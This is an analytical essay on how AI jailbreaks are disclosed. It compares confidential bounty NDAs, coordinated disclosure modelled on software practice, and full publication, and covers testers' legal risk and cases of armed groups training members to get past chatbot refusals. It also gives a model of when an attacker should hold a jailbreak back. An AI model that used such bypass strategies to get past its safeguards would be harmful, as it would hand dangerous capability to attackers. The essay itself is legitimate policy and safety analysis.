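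The Forum has not published figures that would let outsiders judge this claim, such as how many jailbreaks members shared, how quickly, or how many fixes followed. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement is not public either, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it. Because sharing is voluntary, a member could presumably withhold an embarrassing jailbreak.

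The Frontier Model Forum defends confidentiality, arguing that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing a competitive advantage. It also warns against rules that would automatically require a company to report a finding to a regulator if it shares it. The concern is reasonable, since companies may hold back jailbreaks if anything they share could become evidence against them. But confidentiality also prevents the public from checking whether companies share jailbreaks at all.

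The channel also has gaps. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers whose models many people use are not members. The Forum has said it will try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models, and it is still exploring how to share with governments. Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, told a US House subcommittee in June that companies needed clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law lets them share (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He also wanted to know when information that companies volunteer to an agency might become public. He asked policymakers to build on existing channels instead of creating new institutions, whereas Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house.

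### Objections to the confidential programmes

Critics complain most that a participant who disagrees with OpenAI's rejection of a submission cannot show it to an outside expert, because the NDA covers the prompts and the answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, raised this problem when OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty. The users also objected that people outside the programme had no responsible way to report a jailbreak. One interested user wrote that signing an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask". These comments don't show how many skilled testers stay away, but the company may never see the findings of those who do.

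Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, questions why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation about its own flaws, especially when payment is uncertain. A participant who wins $50,000 is at least paid for staying silent, but others may give up the right to publish and receive nothing.

The company also judges how serious the finding is. Anthropic decides by its "sole criteria and discretion" and grades answers against an unpublished rubric. OpenAI's main prize requires an answer to every set question, which leaves less room for argument, but OpenAI decides whether a partial success earns anything. Both companies have a reason to be strict, because a successful universal jailbreak costs them money and makes their safeguards look weak. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, finds that companies dispute its severity ratings, set their own timetables for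 repairs and don't guarantee action.

Providers can publicly cite jailbreak test results that outside testers must keep confidential. In September 2026 OpenAI cited "internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation" as part of its evidence that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor. The claim may well be true, but testers who signed an NDA could not publicly support or dispute it with their own results.

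The most serious objection concerns jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is legally unclear whether a participant in one company's bounty may tell the other companies, or a government. Anthropic's published terms seem fairly clearly to forbid this without its consent, since they contain no exception for either. If the company refuses or never replies, the participant must leave other providers exposed or risk breaking the contract. This undermines one of the best arguments for secrecy, because the risk to other companies' models is a reason to tell those companies quickly as well as to keep the jailbreak from the public.

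Anthropic has partly dealt with this problem in cybersecurity, where its newer channel lets finders alert other affected providers. It could argue that biology calls for more caution because a leaked method might help someone cause an epidemic. That would justify withholding the prompts and answers from the public for a long time, but not withholding them from another provider's safety team or forbidding a general description once the flaw is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an NDA that would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let finders notify governments and other affected companies.

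## The view that jailbreaks should be disclosed after a fix, with legal protection for testers

When outsiders find flaws in software, the usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and the details become public after an embargo. Supporters of the same arrangement for jailbreaks think that permanent secrecy keeps other companies and the public from learning about a danger, while immediate publication gives attackers a working method. They also want legal protection for finders, who usually have to break a provider's rules to test its safeguards.

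### How coordinated disclosure works in software

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in code that a dozen companies have built into their internet routers. She may not know who all twelve are, and some might ignore a stranger's email. She can instead send one report to a coordinator. The best known, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has done this work since 1988.

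CERT/CC examines the report, looks for the companies that use the code and notifies them privately. An embargo then gives them time to write and test a patch. By default, CERT/CC ends the embargo after about 45 days, even if a company has no patch ready, though it can choose another date in unusual circumstances. It then publishes an advisory that describes the flaw, lists the affected products and gives steps users can take to protect themselves.

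The deadline gives slow companies a reason to act, because their customers will soon hear about the flaw whether or not a patch exists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave stress that no vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely under this system, which researchers and vendors settled on only after a long struggle.

Anthropic follows a similar timetable when it finds flaws in other people's software. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy, it aims to share details of critical and high-severity flaws with defenders after 30 days, and details of other flaws after 45 days, although a patch or a compelling security reason can change the date. But Anthropic's NDA for biological jailbreaks has no published end date.

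### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal

In their August 2026 essay, Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers for four changes that each company could make on its own. One is the narrower NDA they propose, which would also let whoever finds a jailbreak describe the work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period.

Another proposal is a public rubric for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It should be detailed enough for a specialist, such as a biosecurity expert, to use it to predict the rating. If the company still grades the reports it receives, the person who found the jailbreak should ideally be able to appeal to an independent expert. Senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule that expert, and the company would publish how often the expert was overruled. A company could still underrate its jailbreaks, but outsiders could see a pattern.

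They also want reporting channels to stay open all year and to cover both CBRN and cyber jailbreaks. OpenAI's move to a continuous biology programme in July meets part of that request. Finally, they want companies to regularly share jailbreaks and fixes with one another, and to publish how much they use the Frontier Model Forum's private channel.

In the longer run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house that would do for jailbreaks roughly what CERT/CC does for software. It would check who the finders are, collect their reports and grade them by one standard. Outside specialists would judge whether the chatbot's answers are really dangerous. The clearing house would then notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. During the embargo, the companies could train their classifiers on data shared by the clearing house. Afterwards, it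 would pay the finder from a fund the companies pay into, help with publication and report how long each model took to fix.

An organisation that collected working jailbreaks for every leading model would solve the problem of finders who may tell only one company, and it would produce figures that nobody outside the industry has now. Its weaknesses are mostly practical. The collection would attract spies and criminals. If the companies funded the organisation, they could threaten to leave when its grades embarrassed them. Identity checks would also put off some finders, especially those who fear legal trouble or publish under a pseudonym.

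A government body might take on some of the work. An American executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a clearing house for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to participate. The clearing house may help when a jailbreak exposes flaws in software, but judging a jailbreak that elicits dangerous biological information requires different specialists and much stricter handling of the evidence.

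### What FLARE-AI sends, and to whom

Part of the system needed for disclosure already exists. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that lets someone write a single report and send it to many organisations. The team included researchers from several American universities and staff from CERT, Google and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

They first compared 12 reporting systems. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to didn't know which channels existed, even at OpenAI and Anthropic. Those who had found a flaw in several companies' models often had to enter much the same information in several forms.

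A reporter using FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Answering "yes" to the last question ends the normal process and brings up guidance on the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are required, but a reporter can fill in up to 30.

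A model's name is rarely enough for its developer to reproduce a problem. Developers told the team that they also need the version, the website or other product through which the person used it, and the person's location. The finished report is a file that software can sort automatically. The finder can just download it, or have FLARE-AI send it through official channels to recipients chosen from dozens of developers, security agencies, coordinators and public databases. FLARE-AI does not keep a central store of reports, so it is a less attractive target than a full clearing house would be.

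Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Security researchers also used prototypes of the form to report real flaws they had already found, and Longpre and colleagues then clarified confusing terms and added missing options such as "unknown". This is reasonable evidence that people can use the form, but not that they will report more jailbreaks or that companies will fix them sooner. The paper leaves both questions to later research.

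When a report names a model, FLARE-AI suggests sending it to incident databases as well as to developers and coordinators. That makes sense for a biased answer about mortgages, but someone reporting a working jailbreak for biological weapons should leave out the public databases, at least until the embargo is over.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, FLARE-AI can pass reports directly into CERT/CC's process, but neither can force a company to respond. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports a complaint from a researcher who, with collaborators from CERT, described several ways around Anthropic's safeguards in July. The researcher says that the company doesn't answer emails about its mistakes and that a jailbreak still works. This is only the researcher's side, but if it is accurate, even someone with collaborators at CERT can struggle to get a reply.

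### Anthropic's open programme for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which opened in July 2026, is closer to the software model than either biology bounty is. Finders report through HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with people who find flaws. They don't sign an NDA, so they can warn other companies and publish on an agreed date.

Anthropic has also said it is creating a team to watch its main reporting channels day and night. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start adding temporary protections as soon as it confirms their severity. It has not promised a time for fixing the others.

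*Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, welcomes the programme as a sign that companies are taking jailbreaks more seriously. It calls the programme a bug bounty, which usually means that finders are paid, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that it is unpaid. If they are right, someone who finds a cyber jailbreak is free to disclose it but receives no money, whereas Anthropic's biology bounty pays finders but keeps them silent even after a fix.

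Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk. The timing supports their view, since Anthropic announced the cyber programme in the same post where it reported that the government had lifted its order against Fable 5. But the greater danger of a leaked biological method could also explain some of the difference.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave go too far in claiming that a person outside the biology bounty has nowhere to take a CBRN jailbreak. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page offers a public form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats, and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) invites people to report jailbreaks by email. But a finder could easily miss these routes. The policy gives one email address for jailbreaks, and the version Anthropic later posted on HackerOne gave another. More importantly, accepting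 reports does not commit Anthropic to answering them or to protecting the people who send them.

### One jailbreak at three companies

To see what the software model would require, suppose a doctoral student finds a jailbreak that makes Company A's chatbot give detailed answers about biological weapons. She suspects it also works on the chatbots of Companies B and C. She has signed no agreement with any of the companies and wants to act responsibly.

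| Day | What happens | What no agreed rule settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | She confirms the jailbreak on A's chatbot, then tries it on B's and C's | Whether she may run these tests, which the companies' terms probably forbid |
| 1 | She writes a report with enough evidence to show the danger | How much of a dangerous answer to include, and how to store it |
| 2 | A coordinator receives the report and forwards it to all three companies | Whether a company has to accept it |
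| 5 | A replies, B sends an automatic message, and C answers that jailbreaks are out of scope | How quickly a company must respond, and what it must say |
| 9 | A rates the jailbreak as critical, and B rates it as moderate | Which scale to use for biology |
| 10 | The coordinator considers warning governments | Which governments to tell, and how much |
| 21 | A's new classifier stops 99% of her attempts, B's stops 80%, and C has done nothing | What counts as a fix |
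| 45 | CERT/CC's usual embargo for software would end | How long an embargo on a jailbreak should last |
| 46 | The coordinator is ready to publish an advisory | Whether to include the method |

Some companies have rules for some of these steps. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of ordinary security flaws within three business days, and has said it will notify the US government of significant jailbreaks. It and several partners have also published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. But the student needs rules that all three companies recognise, because the slowest company can hold up everyone else.

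On her first day, the tester can't be sure that B and C need a warning unless she tests their chatbots, but each test may break another company's terms and produce another set of dangerous answers. With a coordinator, she could test only A's chatbot and let B and C check their own with the prompt she found. That would reduce her legal exposure and the amount of weapons information on her laptop.

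By day 45, C is the main difficulty. CERT/CC's software practice would be to publish anyway, since C has had time to fix the weakness. Publishing the prompt would put pressure on C, but people who have nothing to do with C would bear the risk. The coordinator could instead announce that C's chatbot still has a serious weakness and keep the method private. This would tell attackers where to look, but it would preserve much of the deadline's force, because C would have little to fear from missing the deadline if it couldn't be named publicly.

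### The tester's legal risk

The student could do all this with good intentions and still lose her account or, at worst, be sued or prosecuted. Most of the risk comes from the terms she accepted when she signed up.

In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All five prohibited some form of platform abuse, which often included breaching the model's guardrails or getting around a ban. Anthropic and OpenAI also expressly prohibited using their models to develop weapons. Someone who asks for a nerve agent recipe only to see whether the chatbot refuses could therefore seem to break both rules.

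Davidson and colleagues conclude that the terms would prohibit research into breaching guardrails even when it is red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). They also point out that OpenAI requires its approval for national security work, and say they found no link for requesting it. Their study covers the wording of the terms, not how often companies enforce them. The terms may have changed since, and Anthropic now invites, through its cyber programme, some of the work that its general terms seem to forbid.

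Breaking a website's terms is ordinarily a matter of contract, but testers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. It applies to people who access a computer "without authorization" or exceed their authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the law narrowly. It held that a police officer who searched a license-plate database in return for money had not broken the law, because he was entitled to use the database even though he had misused it.

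A tester who types unusual prompts into an ordinary account has a similar argument, since she is entitled to use the chatbot. But the Court did not decide whether a written rule can limit someone's access or whether only a technical barrier can. A provider might also argue that its classifiers are a technical barrier. Her argument would probably be weaker if the provider had banned her and she had opened a new account to continue.

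In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. That policy makes a prosecution much less likely, but a later administration can withdraw it, and it doesn't stop a company from suing. It also applies to research on security flaws, and a prosecutor might not accept that a chatbot has a security flaw because it will explain how to make a poison.

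Testers also face a less obvious risk from copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office. One exemption already covered good-faith security research when, in the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for another to protect people who test AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour.

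The Copyright Office recommended against exempting this research from section 1201, and the Librarian of Congress followed that advice. The Office accepted that the research was important but found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' terms of service and power to close accounts, which an exemption would not change. It suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to help.

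The refusal therefore hurt testers less than it seems. An exemption would have removed one possible legal claim against them, but companies would have been just as free to ban them. The next regular round is due in 2027, and until then the most useful protection would have to come from the companies.

### Promises not to punish good-faith testers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre and co-authors, asked companies to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow the rules for disclosure. It also asked for protection against account suspensions, which can stop a research project without a lawsuit.

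A ban on suspensions is harder to design. A provider that detects repeated questions about pathogens can't tell whether the person asking is a tester. If it promised not to suspend anyone who claimed to be a researcher, attackers would make the same claim. Longpre and his co-authors suggested having universities or other trusted bodies vet testers in advance, or giving suspended researchers a transparent and independent appeal. Vetting is safer for the public but favours people with academic posts, and many jailbreaks come from hobbyists. An appeal is open to more people but may come too late to save the work.

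*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), also with Longpre as lead author, followed with a larger proposal. It called for standard flaw reports with rules of conduct for testers, company programmes that accept reports of a wide range of flaws and protect those who submit them, and shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone affected. FLARE-AI is an attempt to build that infrastructure, but a reporting tool can't offer legal protection on a company's behalf.

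Anthropic's current policy shows how a safe harbour can fail to protect people who find jailbreaks. The company promises not to take legal action against people who follow its guidelines when looking for technical flaws in its websites and systems. The policy excludes red-teaming of its models and problems with their answers, but its next paragraph welcomes reports of jailbreaks. Anthropic may not intend to sue anyone who reports one, but a cautious university lawyer would notice that the safe harbour does not cover the testing behind these reports.

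HackerOne published a standard promise for AI testing in January 2026, alongside its older one for ordinary security research. A company that adopts it treats good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised, agrees not to take legal action over that testing and waives conflicting parts of its terms. Authorisation matters because liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act can depend on it. Anthropic closed its older disclosure programme in May (Anthropic, 2026). In HackerOne's record of that programme, the field for the general safe harbour is set to "true", while the one for AI is empty. This record doesn't show what protection the newer cyber programme gives.

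Davidson and colleagues prefer to change the contract itself by adding a standard "Research Use" addendum that would expressly permit genuine research, including work on sensitive subjects, under ethical oversight. This would be clearer than a promise to overlook a breach, since the tester would not be in breach. It would suit a university with an ethics committee better than an independent tester without one.

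The strongest commitment of this kind is the ban in the EU's Code of Practice on retaliating against the independent evaluators who test models after release. Companies may neither sue them nor cut off their access, but the evaluators must meet several conditions:

- They must not deliberately disrupt the service or misuse confidential user data.
- They must not use their access in ways that seriously endanger public safety.
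- They must not use their findings to threaten anyone.
- They must follow the company's published disclosure procedure, which normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

Thirty business days is about six weeks, very close to CERT/CC's 45 days, so a software-style deadline for AI findings is already a formal commitment in Europe. But a company may insist on a longer delay in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a systemic risk. A universal biological jailbreak could easily qualify. The clause also protects only evaluators to whom the company has given access, so it doesn't cover our student.

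These promises don't bind prosecutors or other companies whose chatbots the tester also tried, and they don't override criminal laws on spreading weapons information. Under Anthropic's policy, the company alone decides whether the tester acted in good faith. These limits are a bigger problem for a tester whose jailbreak affects the whole industry than for one with a single target, because the first would need a separate promise from each company.

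### Where the comparison with software fails

Much of the procedure for disclosing software flaws doesn't depend on a perfect repair. One private report can reach several companies, an outsider can rate its severity, and the finder can get public credit, whether the flaw is in a router or a language model. These steps would also be the most helpful ones for jailbreaks that work on more than one company's models.

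"After a fix" is hard to apply to jailbreaks, because repairs are often partial and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. An embargo that lasts until no variation of the prompt works may never end, leaving the finder permanently unable to publish. But if the embargo ends as soon as the original prompt fails, publication could show attackers how to write a new one that works.

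A coordinator could reduce this problem by testing the repair against new variations of the jailbreak and agreeing in advance on how often they may still succeed. There is no obvious figure, since a rate that is acceptable for a jailbreak that exposes routine security advice would be much too high for one that helps someone make a pathogen.

Publishing a jailbreak also helps the public less than publishing a software flaw does. When CERT/CC publishes an advisory, the owner of a router can install the patch, and an owner who doesn't hear about it stays exposed. A chatbot's provider changes its safeguards centrally, so users don't have to do anything. Other developers, researchers, regulators and businesses choosing a model would learn the most from an advisory about a jailbreak. Other developers may need the prompt itself, but a coordinator can send it to them privately. The rest usually need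 to know only which models were affected, what kinds of answers the jailbreak produced, how often it worked and how long the repair took.

Anthropic's draft severity scale gives another reason to separate those facts from the method. A jailbreak gets the highest score for discoverability if it is already public and can score zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The company can also raise the overall rating if no fix is likely soon. By this measure, publishing the full method of an unfixable jailbreak would make a serious problem worse, so a rule that always required publication after 45 days would be dangerous. Requiring only the general facts by then would be much easier to defend, and would still be a large change from the current biology NDAs.

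Open-weight models don't fit the procedure well even with that change. Developers can improve the next version, but they can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. An embargo can give companies time to protect the chatbots they run themselves, but it will never end if the finder has to wait until every copy is safe.

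## The view that jailbreaks should be published openly, and who gains when they are

Some people who find jailbreaks reject all embargoes. They post a jailbreak as soon as it works, often with the prompt itself, and believe that this makes the public safer. Computer security had the same argument in the 1990s, when supporters of "full disclosure" published software flaws without waiting for a patch. In a 2007 essay, the security writer Bruce Schneier called full disclosure "a damned good idea". He argued that before it became normal, companies had ignored flaws that researchers reported privately.

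### The argument that secrecy protects slow companies

Providers still leave some private reports of jailbreaks unanswered or dismiss them. Mindgard's *CNN investigation found eight of ten AI chatbots give school shooting planning* (2026) describes two examples. Mindgard, a security firm, obtained advice on school shootings and explosives from Claude and Snapchat's My AI, the two chatbots that had refused most often in the CCDH and CNN test. It emailed Anthropic on 17 April and received what looked like an automatic reply about a banned account. Mindgard says it followed up five times over two weeks without an answer about the jailbreak. Snap replied within a day but closed the report because it saw no direct threat to its users or systems. Mindgard published on 6 May.

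Mindgard also moved slowly, since its timeline dates the discovery to 7 February, almost ten weeks before the first email. But its account supports the claim that a finder who stays silent leaves the company as the only judge of whether anything is wrong. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who oppose posting powerful jailbreaks, expect some frustrated finders to do it to force a quick repair. They cite a researcher who recently published six Microsoft flaws as a warning to companies that make legal threats or break their promises.

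Supporters of publication also argue that customers and regulators cannot judge a safeguard from the provider's description of it. Other researchers can repeat a published test, and other companies can try the same prompt on their own models.

Supporters of open publication also argue that attackers may already know the jailbreaks. Failure First, a small research project, argues in *Should We Publish AI Attacks We Discover?* that many of the methods in its collection have been public for years and that a determined attacker could find the new ones too. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) reasoned similarly when they released the code for an automated attack with their paper *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They told the affected companies beforehand, but thought it "proper to disclose this research in full" because any dedicated team could have discovered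 the attack.

In VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024), the best-known public jailbreaker, who uses the name Pliny, described publishing techniques as "a public service; in a way we're helping do their job for them". Pliny belongs to BT6, a group of 28 hackers that turns down work if it cannot release the data. According to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, this condition was among the reasons Pliny did not take part in an Anthropic challenge that offered $30,000.

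Pliny's own experience weakens the argument that publishing jailbreaks forces providers to fix them. Pliny told VentureBeat that none of the jailbreaks had ever been fully patched, as far as Pliny knew, and that a few retries or changed words usually got an old prompt working again. If that is right, years of publishing did not force complete repairs. Pliny may not mind, having also called guardrails and content filters "relatively fruitless endeavors". Pliny and John V, a fellow BT6 member, argue that locking down closed models is futile when open ones are close behind. That argument supports giving up on safeguards, so it gives people who want better safeguards no reason to publish jailbreaks.

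Publishing a jailbreak can also benefit whoever publishes it. Pliny has done paid contract work testing AI systems, and Mindgard is a security company, so both gain from being known for breaking famous models. This gives them a reason to announce dramatic results early, though it doesn't make their findings wrong.

### Five things a finder can publish

People who argue about "publishing a jailbreak" often mean different things by it. A finder can announce only that a bypass exists, or can also report how often it works, show answers with the dangerous parts removed, describe the general class of method, or post a prompt that anyone can copy. Each step gives outsiders more information, and most also give more to attackers.

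| What the finder publishes | A real case | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| That a bypass exists | The AI Security Institute's statement that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested | Some confidence that searching is worthwhile |
| Success rates | FAR.AI's leaderboard of companies' safeguards | An idea of which product to try first |
| Redacted answers | Mindgard's censored screenshots | Little, if the redaction is thorough |
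| The class of method | Mindgard's account of its general approach | A place to start |
| The working prompt | Pliny's post about GPT-4o | The ability to copy it without any skill |

The scale has exceptions. Carelessly redacted answers can reveal more than a vague description of the method, and Mindgard left some tactical advice legible in its text. Zou and colleagues' code goes beyond the last row, because a user can run it to produce new prompts after a provider has blocked the old ones.

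Few people dispute the first three rows, and Anthropic publishes success rates for its own safeguards. The main exception is the biology bounties, whose NDAs cover even the first row.

Publishing the class of method is more contentious because skilled defenders can use it to write new tests and skilled attackers can use it to rebuild the prompt. Academics also question how much defenders learn. According to a post on ICLR Blogposts, many papers about jailbreaks reveal no new vulnerability, and researchers should avoid working on new jailbreaks without a very good reason.

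A working prompt also helps people with no skill. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and Pliny posted a jailbreak for it at 2:29 p.m. VentureBeat then printed the prompt in full. Its examples of what the prompt unlocked were explicit song lyrics and amateur readings of X-rays, which are embarrassing for OpenAI but hardly dangerous. The same post about a model that could help a trained team make a pathogen would be more dangerous, so a finder's choice of row should depend on what the jailbreak unlocks.

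Withholding the prompt makes a jailbreak claim harder to check. When Pliny announced in June 2026 that Fable 5 had been jailbroken, Anthropic replied that some of the posted answers came from other models and some contained only public information, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026). Readers had no good way to tell who was right. Publishing the prompt and the full answers would have let them check, but so would giving both to an independent laboratory and publishing its verdict.

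### What publication did to software flaws

Software researchers have measured both of the effects that people argue about, faster repairs and more attacks, and found evidence of each.

A study of software vendors gives good support for the claim that secrecy lets companies delay. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT/CC and a security website to estimate that once a flaw became public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also responded faster to more severe flaws.

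Attackers also learn from public announcements. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraș (2012) searched data from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone published them. Attackers had typically used such a flaw for about ten months before it became public, so people who say that attackers may already know about a flaw are sometimes right. But after publication, the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times, because many more attackers then knew about the flaw.

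However, an earlier experiment with decoy computers found that when a vendor patched a previously unknown flaw, attacks on it rose sharply and then declined (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006). The patch had revealed the flaw to attackers, and many computer owners had not installed it. Chatbot users have no patch to install, so the nearest equivalents of these owners are rival companies with the same weakness and people who have already downloaded an open-weight model.

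The easier a flaw is to find independently, the more often attackers will already have it. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart examined more than 200 privately held software exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered fewer than 6% of them in a given year. Half lasted about five years or longer. Keeping a jailbreak secret would protect people for a long time if jailbreaks were rediscovered as rarely, but they are probably much easier to rediscover. This weakens the case for secrecy, but it also means that fixing any one jailbreak adds less protection.

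*The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* adds a reason for caution about all these comparisons, observing that concepts from computer security are particularly well suited to arguing for full and prompt disclosure. It describes how a University of Washington team used this reasoning when it built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code. The security firm Endgame had a similar history of releasing work that its researchers said "could conceivably be used for malicious purposes" in Elastic's *Why we release our security research*, although they called for careful debate before each release. Programmers can usually fix a flaw in code, but nobody can patch a reader's willingness to believe fake news or a person's vulnerability to a toxin.

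### How long public jailbreaks keep working

Older evidence suggests that public jailbreaks could last for months. *Do Anything Now* (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared over about a year. Five succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. The prompts also tended to get longer when OpenAI updated ChatGPT, which suggests that the updates made jailbreaking harder and that people adapted. These models had much weaker protection than today's, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest.

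Defenders can respond much faster if they have an example to work from. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave their system one example of each type of jailbreak and had it generate many similar ones to train a classifier. Their best version cut the success rate of those jailbreaks by a factor of more than 240, and that of unfamiliar variations by a factor of more than 15. The lower figure is more useful because a determined attacker would try variations.

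This result supports getting the prompt to defenders quickly, but it doesn't require the finder to post it publicly. A provider can train on an example from a private email just as well as on one from X. The only advantage of a public post is that it also reaches companies the finder didn't know about or a coordinator forgot.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) measures how well detectors perform as new jailbreaks appear. A detector trained only once gradually got worse and missed 4% of jailbreaks, while one retrained every week missed 0.3% and wrongly flagged one harmless request in a thousand. An important weakness of the test is that the researchers couldn't see which jailbreaks people used each day, so they had to simulate this from votes on a public website where people shared prompts. They assumed that beginners picked the most popular prompts and that experienced users followed the ones gaining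 votes fastest. Someone who never posts or votes would not show up in the data.

Such people may be the most dangerous. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post, uses a simple model to ask when an attacker should save a jailbreak for a more capable chatbot. Suppose the chance that it still works halves every *h* months, while the capability of models doubles every *τ* months and each doubling adds one unit of value to the attacker. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

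U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

and it is highest at Δ = h/ln 2 − τ, or at zero if that figure is negative. The post takes *τ* to be about 4.3 months, from METR's measurements. An attacker should therefore use a jailbreak at once if its half-life is less than about three months. With a half-life of a year, it pays to wait about 13 months, and the expected value is then nearly twice that of using it immediately.

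The post has no data on real attackers, and an attacker who wants to strike next week won't use METR's charts to decide when. But the model does show why a year with few attacks is weak evidence that safeguards are working. It also suggests a possible benefit of publication that supporters rarely mention. If someone publishes a jailbreak that an attacker has been saving, and the companies manage to block it, the attacker can no longer use it. If the companies can't block it, the attacker can still use it, and so can others.

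### Reports from criminals and armed groups

The most detailed evidence about armed groups comes from Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, who conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two factions. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members said foreign jihadists came to their camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders how to use chatbots and get past refusals. Between 30 and 50 people attended one session. If a chatbot still refused, trained members could ask the foreign trainers for help or switch to another account.

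Former members said the group's bombs became more powerful and its attacks better planned as a result. The interviews are good evidence that the group tried to get around safeguards in an organised way, because people from rival factions gave similar accounts. They are much weaker evidence of how much it gained, because the former members relied on memory and Juelich did not measure how much the chatbots helped. She did not claim that the group could not have carried out the attacks without them, or test whether the same methods work on current safeguards.

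Where the trainers got their methods matters to the argument about publication, but it remains unknown. They may have copied them from public websites or worked them out themselves. Either way, the fighters learned the methods in person, so deleting a public post after the first session would not have taken away what they knew.

Some evidence of sharing is more direct. Dnews' *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»*, drawing on material obtained by Al Jazeera, reports that researchers from Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, got into an online forum of Islamic State supporters. They saw members give one another instructions for bypassing AI safeguards. This evidence does not rely on memory, but it does not show that anyone used the instructions successfully. People who act alone may depend more on public sources because they have no trainer to ask. DW describes a 16-year-old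 in Finland who wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates in 2025, though writing a manifesto need not involve a jailbreak.

There is less evidence about ordinary criminals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say whether the Russian cybercriminals they cite found their jailbreaks in public. Latent Space credits Pliny with predicting a method of misusing Claude 11 months before Anthropic disclosed a real case of it. Supporters of publication could say the prediction gave Anthropic fair warning, and opponents could say it gave the attackers an idea, but nobody outside the case can tell which of them is right.

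Researchers rarely see private use of this kind. Juelich said people are generally reluctant to talk about it, and that she could do the study only because she had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade (reported in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026)). Providers see far more because they store conversations, but they choose which cases to publish. They could settle part of the dispute by counting how often users tried a jailbreak before and after someone posted it, much as Bilge and Dumitraș did with software. No provider seems to have published such a count. Without one, nobody can tell how many dangerous users a public jailbreak creates and how many were already using it.

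### Three laws that could apply to a publisher

Someone who finds a jailbreak and publishes it also has to consider criminal law. The best-known laws on weapons information differ in whether they could apply to a prompt that contains no weapons information.

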